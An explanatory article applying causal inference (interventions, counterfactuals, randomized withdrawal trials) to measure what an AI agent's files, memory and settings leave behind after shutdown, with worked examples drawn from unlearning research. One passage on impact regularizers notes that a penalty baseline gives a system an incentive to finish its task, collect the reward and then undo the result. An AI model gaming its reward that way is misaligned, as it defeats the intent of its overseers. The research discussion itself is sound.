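# Interventional and Counterfactual Questions About an AI System's Retained Influence

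## Causal models and the three kinds of causal question

An AI system can affect events after its operators switch it off. The files it wrote stay on disk, people remember its advice, and other programs keep running on settings it chose. Retained influence is the difference these leftovers make, compared with a world in which nobody deployed the system. Measuring it is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions.

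Suppose a company used an AI agent to maintain its servers. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company shut the agent down in March. In April the company's backups failed and it lost customer records. An insurer that covers hundreds of similar companies wants to know how many more failures like this occur among companies that ran such an agent and shut it down than would have occurred if those companies had never run one. The company's chief engineer wants to know whether this agent caused this failure.

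The insurer is asking an interventional question, about how outcomes would be distributed in a population if someone imposed a treatment on it. The engineer is asking a counterfactual question, about what would have happened to the same company under a different treatment, given what did happen there. This is also a single-case question, because it concerns one company and one failure. A large enough experiment can answer the insurer's question but generally not the engineer's. Explaining why requires tools that statisticians, economists and computer scientists developed mostly for medicine and social policy.

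### Equations, noise and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The standard definition comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition, in which a model consists of the variables it explains, the background variables it leaves unexplained, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

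Two explained variables are enough for the backup failure. Let X be 1 for a company that deployed an agent and later shut it down, and 0 for a company that never deployed one. Let Y be 1 if the company's backups fail in April, and 0 if they hold. With made-up numbers, the model might be:

X = V

Y = 1 if U < 0.1 + 0.2X, and 0 otherwise

The noise term V stands for whatever led the company to deploy an agent or not. U is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and stands for everything else that affects the backups, including the age of the disks, the care of the staff, and luck. A low U means fragile backups. Suppose for now that U and V are independent. Then a company that never ran an agent has a failure when its U is below 0.1, and a company that ran one has a failure when its U is below 0.3. The values of U and V determine everything else in the model. Each pair of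 values describes one unit, which here is one company with one deployment or none.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. To find out what would happen if no company deployed an agent, we replace "X = V" with "X = 0" and leave the second equation and the noise distribution unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = 0). The failure rate is 10% under do(X = 0) and 30% under do(X = 1), so the average causal effect is 20 percentage points. A randomized experiment makes the same replacement physically, by using a coin toss instead of the company's own reasons to decide whether it deploys.

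We assume that the intervention leaves the other equation unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for instance when giving a treatment changes how people record the outcome. Something similar could easily happen with agents, since a company that has just shut one down may search its logs for damage and find failures that another company would have missed.

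### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians replace the equations with a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomized experiments and Donald Rubin extended in 1974 to nonexperimental data. Each unit has a potential outcome for each treatment, which is the outcome it would have under that treatment, whether or not it actually received the treatment. Y(1) is what happens to a company's backups if the company deploys an agent and shuts it down, and Y(0) is what happens if the company never deploys one. The effect on that company is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same company, which Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

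The backup model supplies both terms at once. Put X = 0 and then X = 1 into the second equation, with the same U each time, and the companies fall into three groups:

| Noise U | Share of companies | Y(0): never deployed | Y(1): deployed, then shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 10% | backups fail | backups fail |
| from 0.1 up to 0.3 | 20% | backups hold | backups fail |
| 0.3 or more | 70% | backups hold | backups hold |

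The translation also works in reverse. Someone who starts from the potential outcomes can treat the pair (Y(0), Y(1)) as the noise term and have the equation for Y return the member of the pair that matches X. Wang and colleagues give the general construction. The table above is already such a model, with a company's group in place of the number U.

Researchers disagreed for years about how far the two notations are equivalent. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) showed that a structural causal model can represent a set of potential outcomes if and only if the set can be extended to cover every possible intervention without breaking two rules, composition and reversibility. Under composition, forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility concerns feedback. If fixing Z at z makes Y equal y, and fixing Y at y makes Z equal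 z, then Y equals y when neither is fixed. The backup model obeys both rules, so either notation works for it.

Writing Y(1) with a single number in the brackets also assumes that the treatment has only one version and that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's treatment. Vaccines break the second condition because a person's risk of infection depends on who else is vaccinated. AI agents can break both conditions. "Shut down" may mean that someone stopped a process, revoked its credentials or deleted its memory, and the effect on the backups might differ in each case. An agent that leaves a faulty script in a shared code library can cause a failure at a company that never ran the agent.

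### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest is seeing:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

Among companies that happened to run an agent and shut it down, this is the share whose backups failed. The next level is doing:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

This is the share of all companies whose backups would fail if someone made every one of them run an agent and shut it down. The top level is imagining:

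P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Among companies that ran an agent and then had a failure, the probability of necessity is the share whose backups would have worked without the agent.

In the backup model, seeing and doing give the same number because V and U are independent. They differ when the same background factor influences both treatment and outcome. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example with two variables and a single noise term U, again between 0 and 1, that represents a patient's age. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the threshold is slightly lower, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0,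 40% would recover, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. The records rank the treatments in the wrong order because only the oldest patients received the better one. Similarly, if companies ran agents only on their most robust servers, their records would make the agents look better than they are.

The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is harder to see, and Wang and colleagues borrow a coin-toss example to illustrate it. Someone offers a friend $10,000 for calling the toss correctly, and the friend says heads and loses. The interventional effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, since either call wins half the time. But given that the coin landed tails, saying tails would have won the money, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

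The counterfactual question holds this particular toss fixed and changes only the call. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about dice games, where one has to know how the game draws and uses its random numbers to tell whether a changed run would get "the same" roll.

Interventional and counterfactual answers can also differ in what they imply about past decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. If everyone took it, 25% would survive; if nobody did, 40% would, so treating everyone would be worse than treating no one. But these rates alone can't tell us whether the doctors were right to withhold the drug from the particular patients who went without it. They were, because only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would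 have lived with the drug, while about 89% of those who survived would have died with it. A theorem in the same work shows that, in almost every structural causal model, the interventional answers don't fully determine the counterfactual ones.

### Computing a counterfactual

Given the equations, computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. The engineer's company ran an agent and had a failure, so X = 1 and Y = 1.

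1. Infer the noise from what happened. A failure at a company that ran an agent means that U was below 0.3. Within that range every value is still equally likely.
2. Change the equation. Replace "X = V" with "X = 0".
3. Recompute Y with the inferred noise. Without an agent, the backups fail only if U is below 0.1, which covers a third of the range from 0 to 0.3.

The probability that the backups would have failed anyway is therefore one third, and the probability of necessity is two thirds. The interventional calculation instead gives 90%, the share of companies whose backups stay intact under do(X = 0). That figure averages over all companies, including the sturdy ones, but the engineer already knows that this company's backups failed, so it cannot be one of them. Drawing new noise after the change, instead of keeping the noise inferred in step 1, would discard that information.

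The two thirds figure describes companies with this record, but the engineer asked about one company. In the model, that company has a single value of U, which determines whether the agent made the difference. The two thirds reflects our uncertainty about whether it did. Sometimes the record determines U exactly and removes this uncertainty. Suppose the outcome H is the number of hours of lost data, and H = 2X + U, with U now in hours. If a company ran an agent and lost five hours of data, its U must be 3, so it would have lost three hours without the agent.

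Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, say that this kind of calculation requires a model of how the data arose and noise that can be inferred from the record. Usually neither is available. They add that the calculation treats each unit's potential outcome as fixed, whereas ordinary statistical modelling treats it as random.

### Identification and the amount of data

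The insurer and the engineer do not have the equations. They have records, or perhaps experimental results, and they need to know whether that kind of data could ever answer their questions. A quantity is identified if the available kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, express this as a requirement that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same answer to the question. The quantity is not identified if even one such pair gives different answers.

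Bareinboim and colleagues supply such a pair for the step from seeing to doing. Both models start from two fair coins.

In the first model, one coin determines whether a patient takes a treatment and the other determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect on recovery. In the second, patients take the treatment when their two coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they are treated and the first coin is tails and the second is heads. Without intervention, no patient meets that second condition, because patients whose coins differ go untreated.

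Both models therefore produce the same records. A quarter of patients take the treatment and recover, a quarter take it and do not, and the untreated half splits the same way. But if someone gave the treatment to everybody, the recovery rate would stay at 50% in the first model and rise to 75% in the second. More records of this kind would not help to choose between the models, but a randomized trial would.

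Having too little data is a different problem from non-identification. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish the variability of finite samples from the limits on what anyone can infer "even from an infinite number of observations". In the backup model, an experiment with 50 companies in each group would estimate the 20-point effect with a standard error of about 8 points. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error falls below 1 point. Adding companies reduces this kind of uncertainty, but a quantity that is not identified requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

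Data can still narrow down a quantity without identifying it. Basse and Bojinov use the term "identification region" for the set of values compatible with the data and the assumptions. Suppose 90 out of 100 companies report on their backups, and 18 of them had a failure. The share of failures among all 100 then lies between 18% and 28%, depending on how many of the other ten had one. If we assume that those ten had failures at the same rate as the 90, the region shrinks to a single value, 20%. The 90 reports cannot refute that assumption, so confidence in the 20% figure depends on other reasons for believing the assumption.

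Identification also does not guarantee a usable estimate. *What can be estimated?* (2019) objects to the common use of "identifiable" to mean "estimable from data", since estimating a quantity may require knowing more about the causal functions than proofs of identification usually assume. Bynum and colleagues propose a more practical test, in which a computer searches for an estimator that comes within a chosen error, with a chosen probability, at the available sample size. The result depends on the search and on the range of models it considers.

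### Separate and joint distributions

The column totals in the table of companies give the separate distribution of each potential outcome. Backups fail at 10% of companies under Y(0) and at 30% under Y(1). The rows show both outcomes for each company, which gives their joint distribution. Wu and Wang use this distinction to classify causal quantities. They call a quantity interventional if it depends only on the separate distributions of the potential outcomes, and counterfactual if it depends on their joint distribution or on the values for particular individuals. Quantities that nest one hypothetical treatment inside another also count as counterfactual.

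The rule is useful because it matches what we can learn from an experiment. With randomization, we learn one column from the treated group and the other from the untreated group. We never observe both outcomes for the same unit, so we can't see how the two columns line up.

Wu and Wang use two groups of patients to show what the columns leave out. In both groups, 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% with it, so the average effect is 20 points in each. In the first group, the treatment saves 20% of patients and kills nobody; 40% live either way and 40% die either way. In the second, it saves 50% and kills 30%; 10% live either way and 10% die either way. The average effect is the same because it is the share helped minus the share harmed, which is 20 minus 0 in the first group and 50 minus 30 in the second.

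The insurer asked how many more failures occur, which we can calculate from the column totals as 30% minus 10%. If the insurer had asked at what share of companies the agent made the difference between failure and no failure, the wording would have been almost the same, but the answer would depend on the joint distribution. The probability of necessity also depends on it. Answering the engineer's question requires still more information, because it is about the value for one company. Wu and Wang treat such individual questions as a separate and more demanding class within the counterfactual level. Individual values determine the joint distribution, which in turn determines the separate distributions, but the separate distributions don't determine the joint one, and the joint one doesn't determine the individual values. Even if we knew exactly how many patients the treatment saves and how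 many it kills, we would not know which kind of patient a given person is.

The average effect among the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1], is a common quantity that can be classed as either interventional or counterfactual. Here it is the average difference that agents made at the companies that ran them. In Pearl's notation it combines an imagined treatment with an observed one, so it can count as counterfactual. Wu and Wang class it as interventional because it needs only the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) within the treated group. The disagreement is only about labels, since the conditions for identifying the quantity are the same under both conventions. Under randomization, it equals the average effect in the whole population. An experiment can therefore answer "How much difference did the agents we deployed make, on average?", although this may sound like the engineer's question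 because it asks about what really happened.

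## What retained influence is and which outcomes it compares

The backup model compared companies that ran an agent and then shut it down with companies that never ran one. The 20-point difference between the two groups was a retained influence. But the model left out companies that still run their agents, so the comparison can't show how much of an agent's influence a shutdown removes.

### Three conditions and three contrasts

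A deployment is one AI system at work in one environment, such as a company. Withdrawal is a specified act that ends the system's operation or authority. Each deployment has two fixed dates, the day the company could start the system and a later day when it could withdraw it. This gives three possible histories: the company never deploys the system, deploys it and withdraws it on the second date, or deploys it and keeps it.

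The day after the second date, a company that has withdrawn its system and a company that never had one are both operating without it, but their servers may be in very different states. Statisticians face the same problem in experiments that switch a treatment on and off, because earlier treatment carries over into later periods. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) therefore lets each potential outcome depend on the whole path of treatments up to that point. If 1 marks a period with the system running and 0 a period without it, the three paths here are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

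Each deployment therefore has three potential outcomes, Y(never), Y(withdrawn) and Y(kept), which give three contrasts:

Total influence = Y(kept) − Y(never)

Withdrawal effect = Y(kept) − Y(withdrawn)

Retained influence = Y(withdrawn) − Y(never)

Total influence is the sum of the other two, because Y(withdrawn) cancels when we add them. This holds for each deployment, so it also holds for averages over any group of deployments.

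For a running example, suppose that companies use an agent to maintain their servers, and that the outcome is a serious outage in the six months after the withdrawal date. We count the same six months in all three conditions. The figures are invented:

| Condition | Companies with an outage |
|---|---|
| Never deployed | 40% |
| Deployed, then withdrawn | 60% |
| Deployed and kept | 70% |

The total influence is 30 percentage points, of which withdrawal removes 10 and leaves 20. An operator who compared only the last two rows would see that withdrawal makes outages rarer but might never learn that two thirds of the agent's influence remains. As in the backup model, the 20 points are a net figure, equal to the share of companies where the leftovers cause an outage minus the share where they prevent one.

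Many studies include only two of the three conditions. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) show a language-model agent a made-up secret, let it build up its memory, and then delete the original record. A matched agent goes through the same steps without seeing the secret. The difference in how often a questioner recovers the secret from the two agents is the retained influence of that one exposure. The researchers point out that this difference does not measure what fraction of the retrievable information survived the deletion. Measuring that would require a third agent that saw the secret and kept the record.

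Researchers working on low-impact AI, who try to penalize a system for changing the world too much, have used the other two contrasts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two baselines for the penalty. One is the state the world would have reached if the system had done nothing from the start, so the penalty depends on total influence. The other is the state the world would reach if the system did nothing from the previous moment on, which is close to a withdrawal effect. Because the first baseline penalizes any difference from the world without the system, it gives the system a reason to finish its task, collect the reward and then undo the result.

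### What happens if nobody deploys the system

"Never deployed" also needs to be specified. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with an AI to the world in which nobody successfully turns it on. To make the second world possible, they imagine sending the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They concede in a footnote that people who saw the signal fail would probably just try again.

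Similarly, a company that did not deploy this agent in January might deploy it in February, buy a rival product or hire a contractor. Suppose contractors would have left 55% of companies with an outage. Measured against contractors, the retained influence in the running example is 5 points instead of 20. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the comparison history in the quantity it defines, and allows that history to contain a different form of AI assistance. In the running example, "never deployed" means that the company goes on maintaining its servers as it did before.

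### Versions of withdrawal

Like "shut down" in the backup model, "withdrawal" covers several different acts. The table lists five of them.

| Act | What it ends | What can still carry influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | New actions by that copy of the agent | Settings, scripts, scheduled jobs, memory, credentials that other programs can use |
| Revoke credentials | Access to the systems that those credentials open | Earlier changes to those systems, data copied out before, other accounts |
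| Delete memory | Retrieval of the records that the operator removes | Summaries, search indexes, backups, model weights |
| Recall outputs | Use of the files and messages that recipients give up | Copies, decisions that people already took, what they remember |
| Retrain successors | What later models learned from the agent's outputs | Memory stores, files and tools that supply the same information |

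A company can combine these acts, and each combination is another treatment with its own Y(withdrawn). *Extending the sufficient component cause model* attributes unstable causal effects in general to exposures that seem to be single but have several versions nobody has distinguished.

An average over versions is meaningful only for a particular mix of those versions. Suppose that half the companies in the running example only stop the process, and 68% of these have an outage. The other half also delete the agent's memory and reverse its settings, and 52% of these have an outage. Together they produce the 60% in the table. If three quarters of companies chose the thorough version next year, the rate would fall to 56% and the retained influence from 20 points to 16, even though neither version had become more effective. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019)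 raises the same issue with breastfeeding. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, so an estimated effect of "starting" applies only where the mix of versions is the same.

*Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes a memory system in which the "delete" command hides an entry from ordinary retrieval but keeps its content for later inspection. An auditor who read only the list of commands would believe that the content was gone.

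### What carries influence past a withdrawal

Much of what we know about retained influence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular information from an AI system. Most of this work concerns a single fact or message rather than a whole deployment, but the carriers of influence are the same.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who gives her AI agent the new code to her door. The agent records the code in a note and in its summary of that day's messages, and the following week it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. If Alice then asks the agent to forget her message and the operator deletes it, the note, the summary and the profile entry remain. The code may also survive in unused pages of the database, the agent's search index and last night's backup. The researchers read the source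 code of mem0, an open-source memory program for agents, and found that its delete operation copies the memory's old text into a history table.

Deleting everything the agent derived from the message may still not be enough. According to *MemCut* (2026), people leave indirect evidence of a fact in other conversations, and a model can often infer the fact from that evidence after the original disclosure is gone. This happened even when the store held only the raw conversation, with no summaries.

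An agent that is still running can hold information in more places. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, list summaries of earlier turns, plans for actions not yet taken, and a cache of intermediate computations. They judge forgetting by comparing the agent with a twin that never saw the information, which is the "never deployed" condition applied to a single input. They prove that restoring an earlier state and replaying the session without that input can reproduce the twin exactly. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has made no lasting changes outside itself in the meantime, but an agent that has maintained servers for months will usually have made thousands.

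Model weights can carry influence separately from memory. If a company trains a successor on the old agent's transcripts, clearing the old agent's memory does not change the successor. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns that weights and external memory can contaminate each other again if an operator cleans only one. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) add tools as a third route in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, since an agent that has lost a fact from both its weights and its memory can look it up again.

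Other carriers are beyond the operator's reach. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces information into files, messages, memory shared by several agents, replicas on other machines, and the records of outside services. A replica can restore what the operator deleted elsewhere. An outside service may confirm that it has removed a record, but the operator often cannot check. Correcting a record does not undo its disclosure to someone who has already read it.

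A withdrawn system can also retain influence through people and institutions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes staff who follow workflows that assume the system's outputs, databases that keep its classifications, and employees who lose skills they stopped practising. Amazon worked on an experimental recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it penalized women, but no independent account shows how the tool affected later hiring, and Frimpong calls any claim that it did an inference. The Dutch childcare benefits case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag benefit claims as possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. To measure the algorithm's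 retained influence from this record, one would also have to estimate how many families officials would have accused without it.

Finding a carrier therefore doesn't establish how much influence remains. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an entry can stay in a memory store after it has stopped contributing to any decision, and that a useful procedure can remain after every record of the episode it was learned from is gone. An inventory of leftover files can help an operator decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how many outages the files cause, and an empty inventory doesn't prove that the influence is zero.

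### Cases that test the definition

Suppose the agent chose a timeout setting that later brings down the servers, and that without the agent the company's own engineers would have chosen the same setting. The outage happens in both histories, so the retained influence on this company is zero, even though the outage came about through the agent's setting. The definition measures only the difference between outcomes, but someone repairing the servers also needs to know how the outage came about. Saleh and colleagues keep these two questions separate in their measurements. They count a questioner's recovery of a deleted secret as a disclosure even when the agent that never saw the secret also reveals it.

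It also matters whether the other source is independent of the agent. If a successor looks up a password on a web page that would have existed without the old agent, the page contributes nothing to retained influence, but if the old agent published the page, it is one of the carriers of that influence.

Influence also changes with time, so a retained influence needs a date or a period. The simplest pattern is a steady fade, which *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) works out for two systems that have different histories but the same set-up from some reset onwards. Let d be the gap between them at the reset, β the value of one unit of gap per period, λ the fraction of the gap that survives each period, and γ the discount on later periods. The whole inherited difference is then worth

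βd + βdγλ + βd(γλ)² + … = βd / (1 − γλ)

Suppose that what an agent leaves behind causes 20 extra outages per 100 companies in the first month. Without discounting, the total over time is 40 extra outages per 100 companies if half of the effect survives each month, and 200 if 90% survives. The result of a first-month survey would be 20 in both cases.

Some influence grows instead. Frimpong describes how a system's classifications enter an organization's records, where later decisions treat them as facts and produce more records of the same kind. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that retained influence can also change solely because the comparison group changes. If ageing hardware raised the outage rate from 40% to 50% at companies that never had an agent, while the rate stayed at 60% at companies that withdrew theirs, retained influence would halve even though the companies that withdrew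 their agents had not recovered.

Retained influence can be beneficial as well as harmful. An agent that wrote good monitoring scripts before its withdrawal might leave companies with an outage rate of 25% instead of 40%, which is a retained influence of −15 points. Removing the scripts along with the agent would then raise the outage rate. The same deployment can also have both good and bad lasting effects. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which medical students trained with an AI that was usually right but systematically wrong about one class of cases. When the students later worked alone, they were slightly more accurate than other students on the kinds of cases the AI had got right, but they repeated its error on the kind it had got wrong. An average over all cases could be near zero and hide both effects.

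The hardest case for the definition is a withdrawal that itself causes the outcome. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) describes software agents that keep working after someone deletes part of their record of earlier steps. When the deletion left fragments of text behind, the agents sometimes mistook them for damage to the code and tried to repair it. With half of the tool output deleted immediately in this way, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with 8 when a notice marked each deletion instead.

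If a company causes an outage by stopping its server agent halfway through a backup, the outage counts towards retained influence, although no file or memory of the agent's caused it. This is because a company that never deployed an agent has none to stop. With outage rates of 40% for never deployed, 60% for withdrawn and 45% for kept, total influence is 5 points, the withdrawal effect is −15, and retained influence is 20. The last two still add up to total influence, but it no longer makes sense to ask what share of the influence withdrawal removed. The operator can still learn from the negative withdrawal effect that this version of withdrawal is worse than leaving the agent on. Comparing it with a gentler version, such as letting the agent finish its jobs first, would show how much of the harm comes from the manner of stopping.

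A milder form of this problem arises when people lose a tool they relied on. Staff may handle outages worse after an agent is withdrawn than before. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution against concluding that the agent eroded their skills, because the staff may be just as able as ever and simply lack the tool. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing these staff with similar staff who never had the agent, rather than with their own assisted performance, provided that both groups do the same work without it.

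### Intent and capability

Retained influence does not depend on what an AI system was trying to do. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but nobody, including the AI, could have predicted it. They would not call this high impact, since any number of small events could have swung such an election, and they propose to measure only changes that were predictable in advance. Averaging over many deployments would also hide the breakfast's effect, because some breakfasts would help Alice and others would help her opponent. The average would be close to zero even though the effect in this one election was large. An average retained influence well above zero is not evidence of intent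 either, since a careless agent that leaves the same faulty script on every server would produce one.

Retained influence is also different from what a system can still do. Xu and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to use a tool from its permission to use it, and note that removing either one leaves the results of earlier tool use in place. An agent with no credentials and no running process can therefore have a large retained influence through settings it changed earlier. Conversely, a company may store a complete copy of a powerful agent after a trial run that changed nothing. Until somebody starts that copy or acts on its existence, the agent's retained influence on the company's servers is zero.

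## What a randomized withdrawal experiment establishes

Suppose a company withdraws an old agent and starts a successor that keeps making the same choices. The old agent's notes may have shaped those choices, or both agents may have done what the operator wanted. Even a complete and accurate log may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why logs are not enough

Let P be the data centre that a company's operator prefers, North or South. N is the data centre that the old agent's notes recommend, and S is the one that the successor uses. Half of all operators prefer each. Here are two models of what happens:

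Copying model: N = P, and S = N

Shared-preference model: N = P, and S = P

In both models, all three entries in a company's log always match, and half of the logs show North. More logs of the same kind would show the same pattern.

At each company, a coin toss decides whether someone wipes the notes before the successor starts. A successor that looks for notes and finds none uses North by default. The table shows how often the successor then uses the operator's preferred data centre.

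| Model | Notes intact | Notes wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 50% |
| Shared preference | 100% | 100% |

It also matters that a coin flip decides whether notes are wiped. If only operators who prefer North wiped their notes, every successor without notes would use North under either model, and the two models would again look alike.

Copying is rarely perfect. If the old agent sometimes wrote down the wrong data centre, we could check whether the successor followed the notes or the preference in those cases. That requires somebody to have recorded the preference, and it fails if an unrecorded factor affected both the notes and the successor. Errors also don't help us distinguish some causal structures. Wang and colleagues give the standard pair, A → B → C and A ← B → C. Let A be the old agent's notes, B a configuration file and C the successor's choice. A and C are unrelated once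 we know B, whether the notes shaped the file or the file shaped the notes, so the pattern in the data is the same. Timestamps might settle that case by showing when someone wrote a file, but they don't show when a preference formed.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about people. A user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes pay off, and an observer sees only the choices. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but the user overlooks a quarter of the successes, the user produces the same distribution of choices as an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60% of the time, however long the observer watches. An intervention can separate two models only if they predict different responses to it. For example, forcing a run of failures can expose a user who discounts bad news about a favourite option, but not one who only overlooks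 successes, because that user sees failures as accurately as anybody else.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) gives an early demonstration with AI agents. In its small "mimic" world, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and picks a direction at random, while the other tries to match it and occasionally fails. Watching them leaves the probability that blue leads at 0.5, whatever they do. The researchers then pushed red to the left. If blue also went left, the probability that blue was the leader fell to 0.36, and if blue went right, it rose to 0.82. A single push leaves some doubt because a leader goes left half the time. If blue went right after each of two independent pushes, the probability would be about 0.96.

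In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers erased every mention of one technique from a working agent's memory files, which weakened the skill that depended on it and left the agent's other scores unchanged. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) refines this method by splitting each run into three continuations: one with its notes intact, one with blank notes and one with notes from a different task. The mismatched notes help distinguish the effect of losing relevant content from the effect of finding an empty file.

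### Why random assignment works

A withdrawal experiment applies the same idea to whole deployments. It randomly assigns each company to one of the three conditions of the running example: never deployed, deployed and then withdrawn, or deployed and kept. Let Z be the assigned condition. The argument that the experiment measures average retained influence has three steps.

1. A company that withdraws its agent shows us its outcome under withdrawal. The average outcome in the withdrawn group is therefore an average of Y(withdrawn) over the companies in that group: E[Y | Z = withdrawn] = E[Y(withdrawn) | Z = withdrawn].
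2. The draw ignores everything about a company, including its three potential outcomes. Apart from chance, the companies in the withdrawn group therefore have the same average Y(withdrawn) as all the companies in the trial: E[Y(withdrawn) | Z = withdrawn] = E[Y(withdrawn)].
3. The same holds for the never-deployed group. Subtracting one group average from the other gives E[Y(withdrawn)] − E[Y(never)], the average retained influence.

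Ordinary records lack step 2. Suppose half of all companies have fragile servers. With an agent deployed and withdrawn, 80% of fragile companies and 40% of sturdy ones have an outage. Without any agent, the rates are 60% and 20%, so retained influence is 20 percentage points in both groups. Suppose also that fragile companies are more likely to buy agents and then get rid of them, so they make up three quarters of the companies that withdrew an agent and one quarter of those that never had one. The records then show outages at 70% of the former users and 30% of the others, a difference of 40 points, which is twice the true figure.

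We could correct for this by comparing fragile companies with fragile ones and sturdy with sturdy, then averaging the two differences. Wang and colleagues trace this adjustment to 1844. This works if someone measured fragility and nothing else that affects outages differs between the groups. A random draw balances fragility and every other trait companies had before the trial, without anyone measuring them.

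The random draw guarantees only some of what the argument needs. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomize within a single run of an agent, tossing a coin at each point where a reviewer could check the agent's next action. Of the assumptions they list, the coin tosses ensure that each assignment is independent of what would have happened later, given the recorded history, and that both options have a chance of occurring. The tosses do not ensure that the recorded treatment is the one the agent received, or that one run leaves the others unaffected, and these two assumptions cause much of the trouble in withdrawal trials.

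### Estimating the running example

Suppose a trial assigns 200 deployments to each condition, counting a company in the never-deployed group as a deployment that did not happen. The results match the rates given earlier:

| Condition | Companies | Companies with an outage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Deployed, then withdrawn | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Deployed and kept | 200 | 140 | 70% |

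The estimated retained influence is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one such trial to the next, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 0.10 to 0.30. The estimated withdrawal effect is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. So the trial gives strong evidence that the withdrawn agents left something harmful behind, but much weaker evidence that withdrawing them helped.

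Whether that weaker evidence is enough depends on the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The evidence for retained influence easily meets this stricter threshold, but the evidence for a withdrawal effect does not. The trial would need about 600 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true withdrawal effect of 10 points at that threshold.

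The two estimates also share the withdrawn group, so a chance error in that group pushes them in opposite directions. If that group had ten extra outages by chance, the trial would overstate retained influence by 5 points and understate the withdrawal effect by the same amount, leaving the estimate of total influence unchanged.

### Trials without a never-deployed group

An operator that already runs agents everywhere can withdraw half of them at random and compare the two halves. This measures the withdrawal effect but not retained influence, because every company in the trial has already had agents and the operator can't observe its outcome without deployment. Suppose the outage rate is 60% where agents were withdrawn and 70% where they were kept. Retained influence is 20 points if the rate without any deployment would have been 40%, zero if it would have been 60%, and −10 points if it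 would have been 70%. The trial results are equally compatible with all three. Since the never-deployed rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, retained influence could lie anywhere from −40 to 60 points, and enlarging the trial would not narrow that range.

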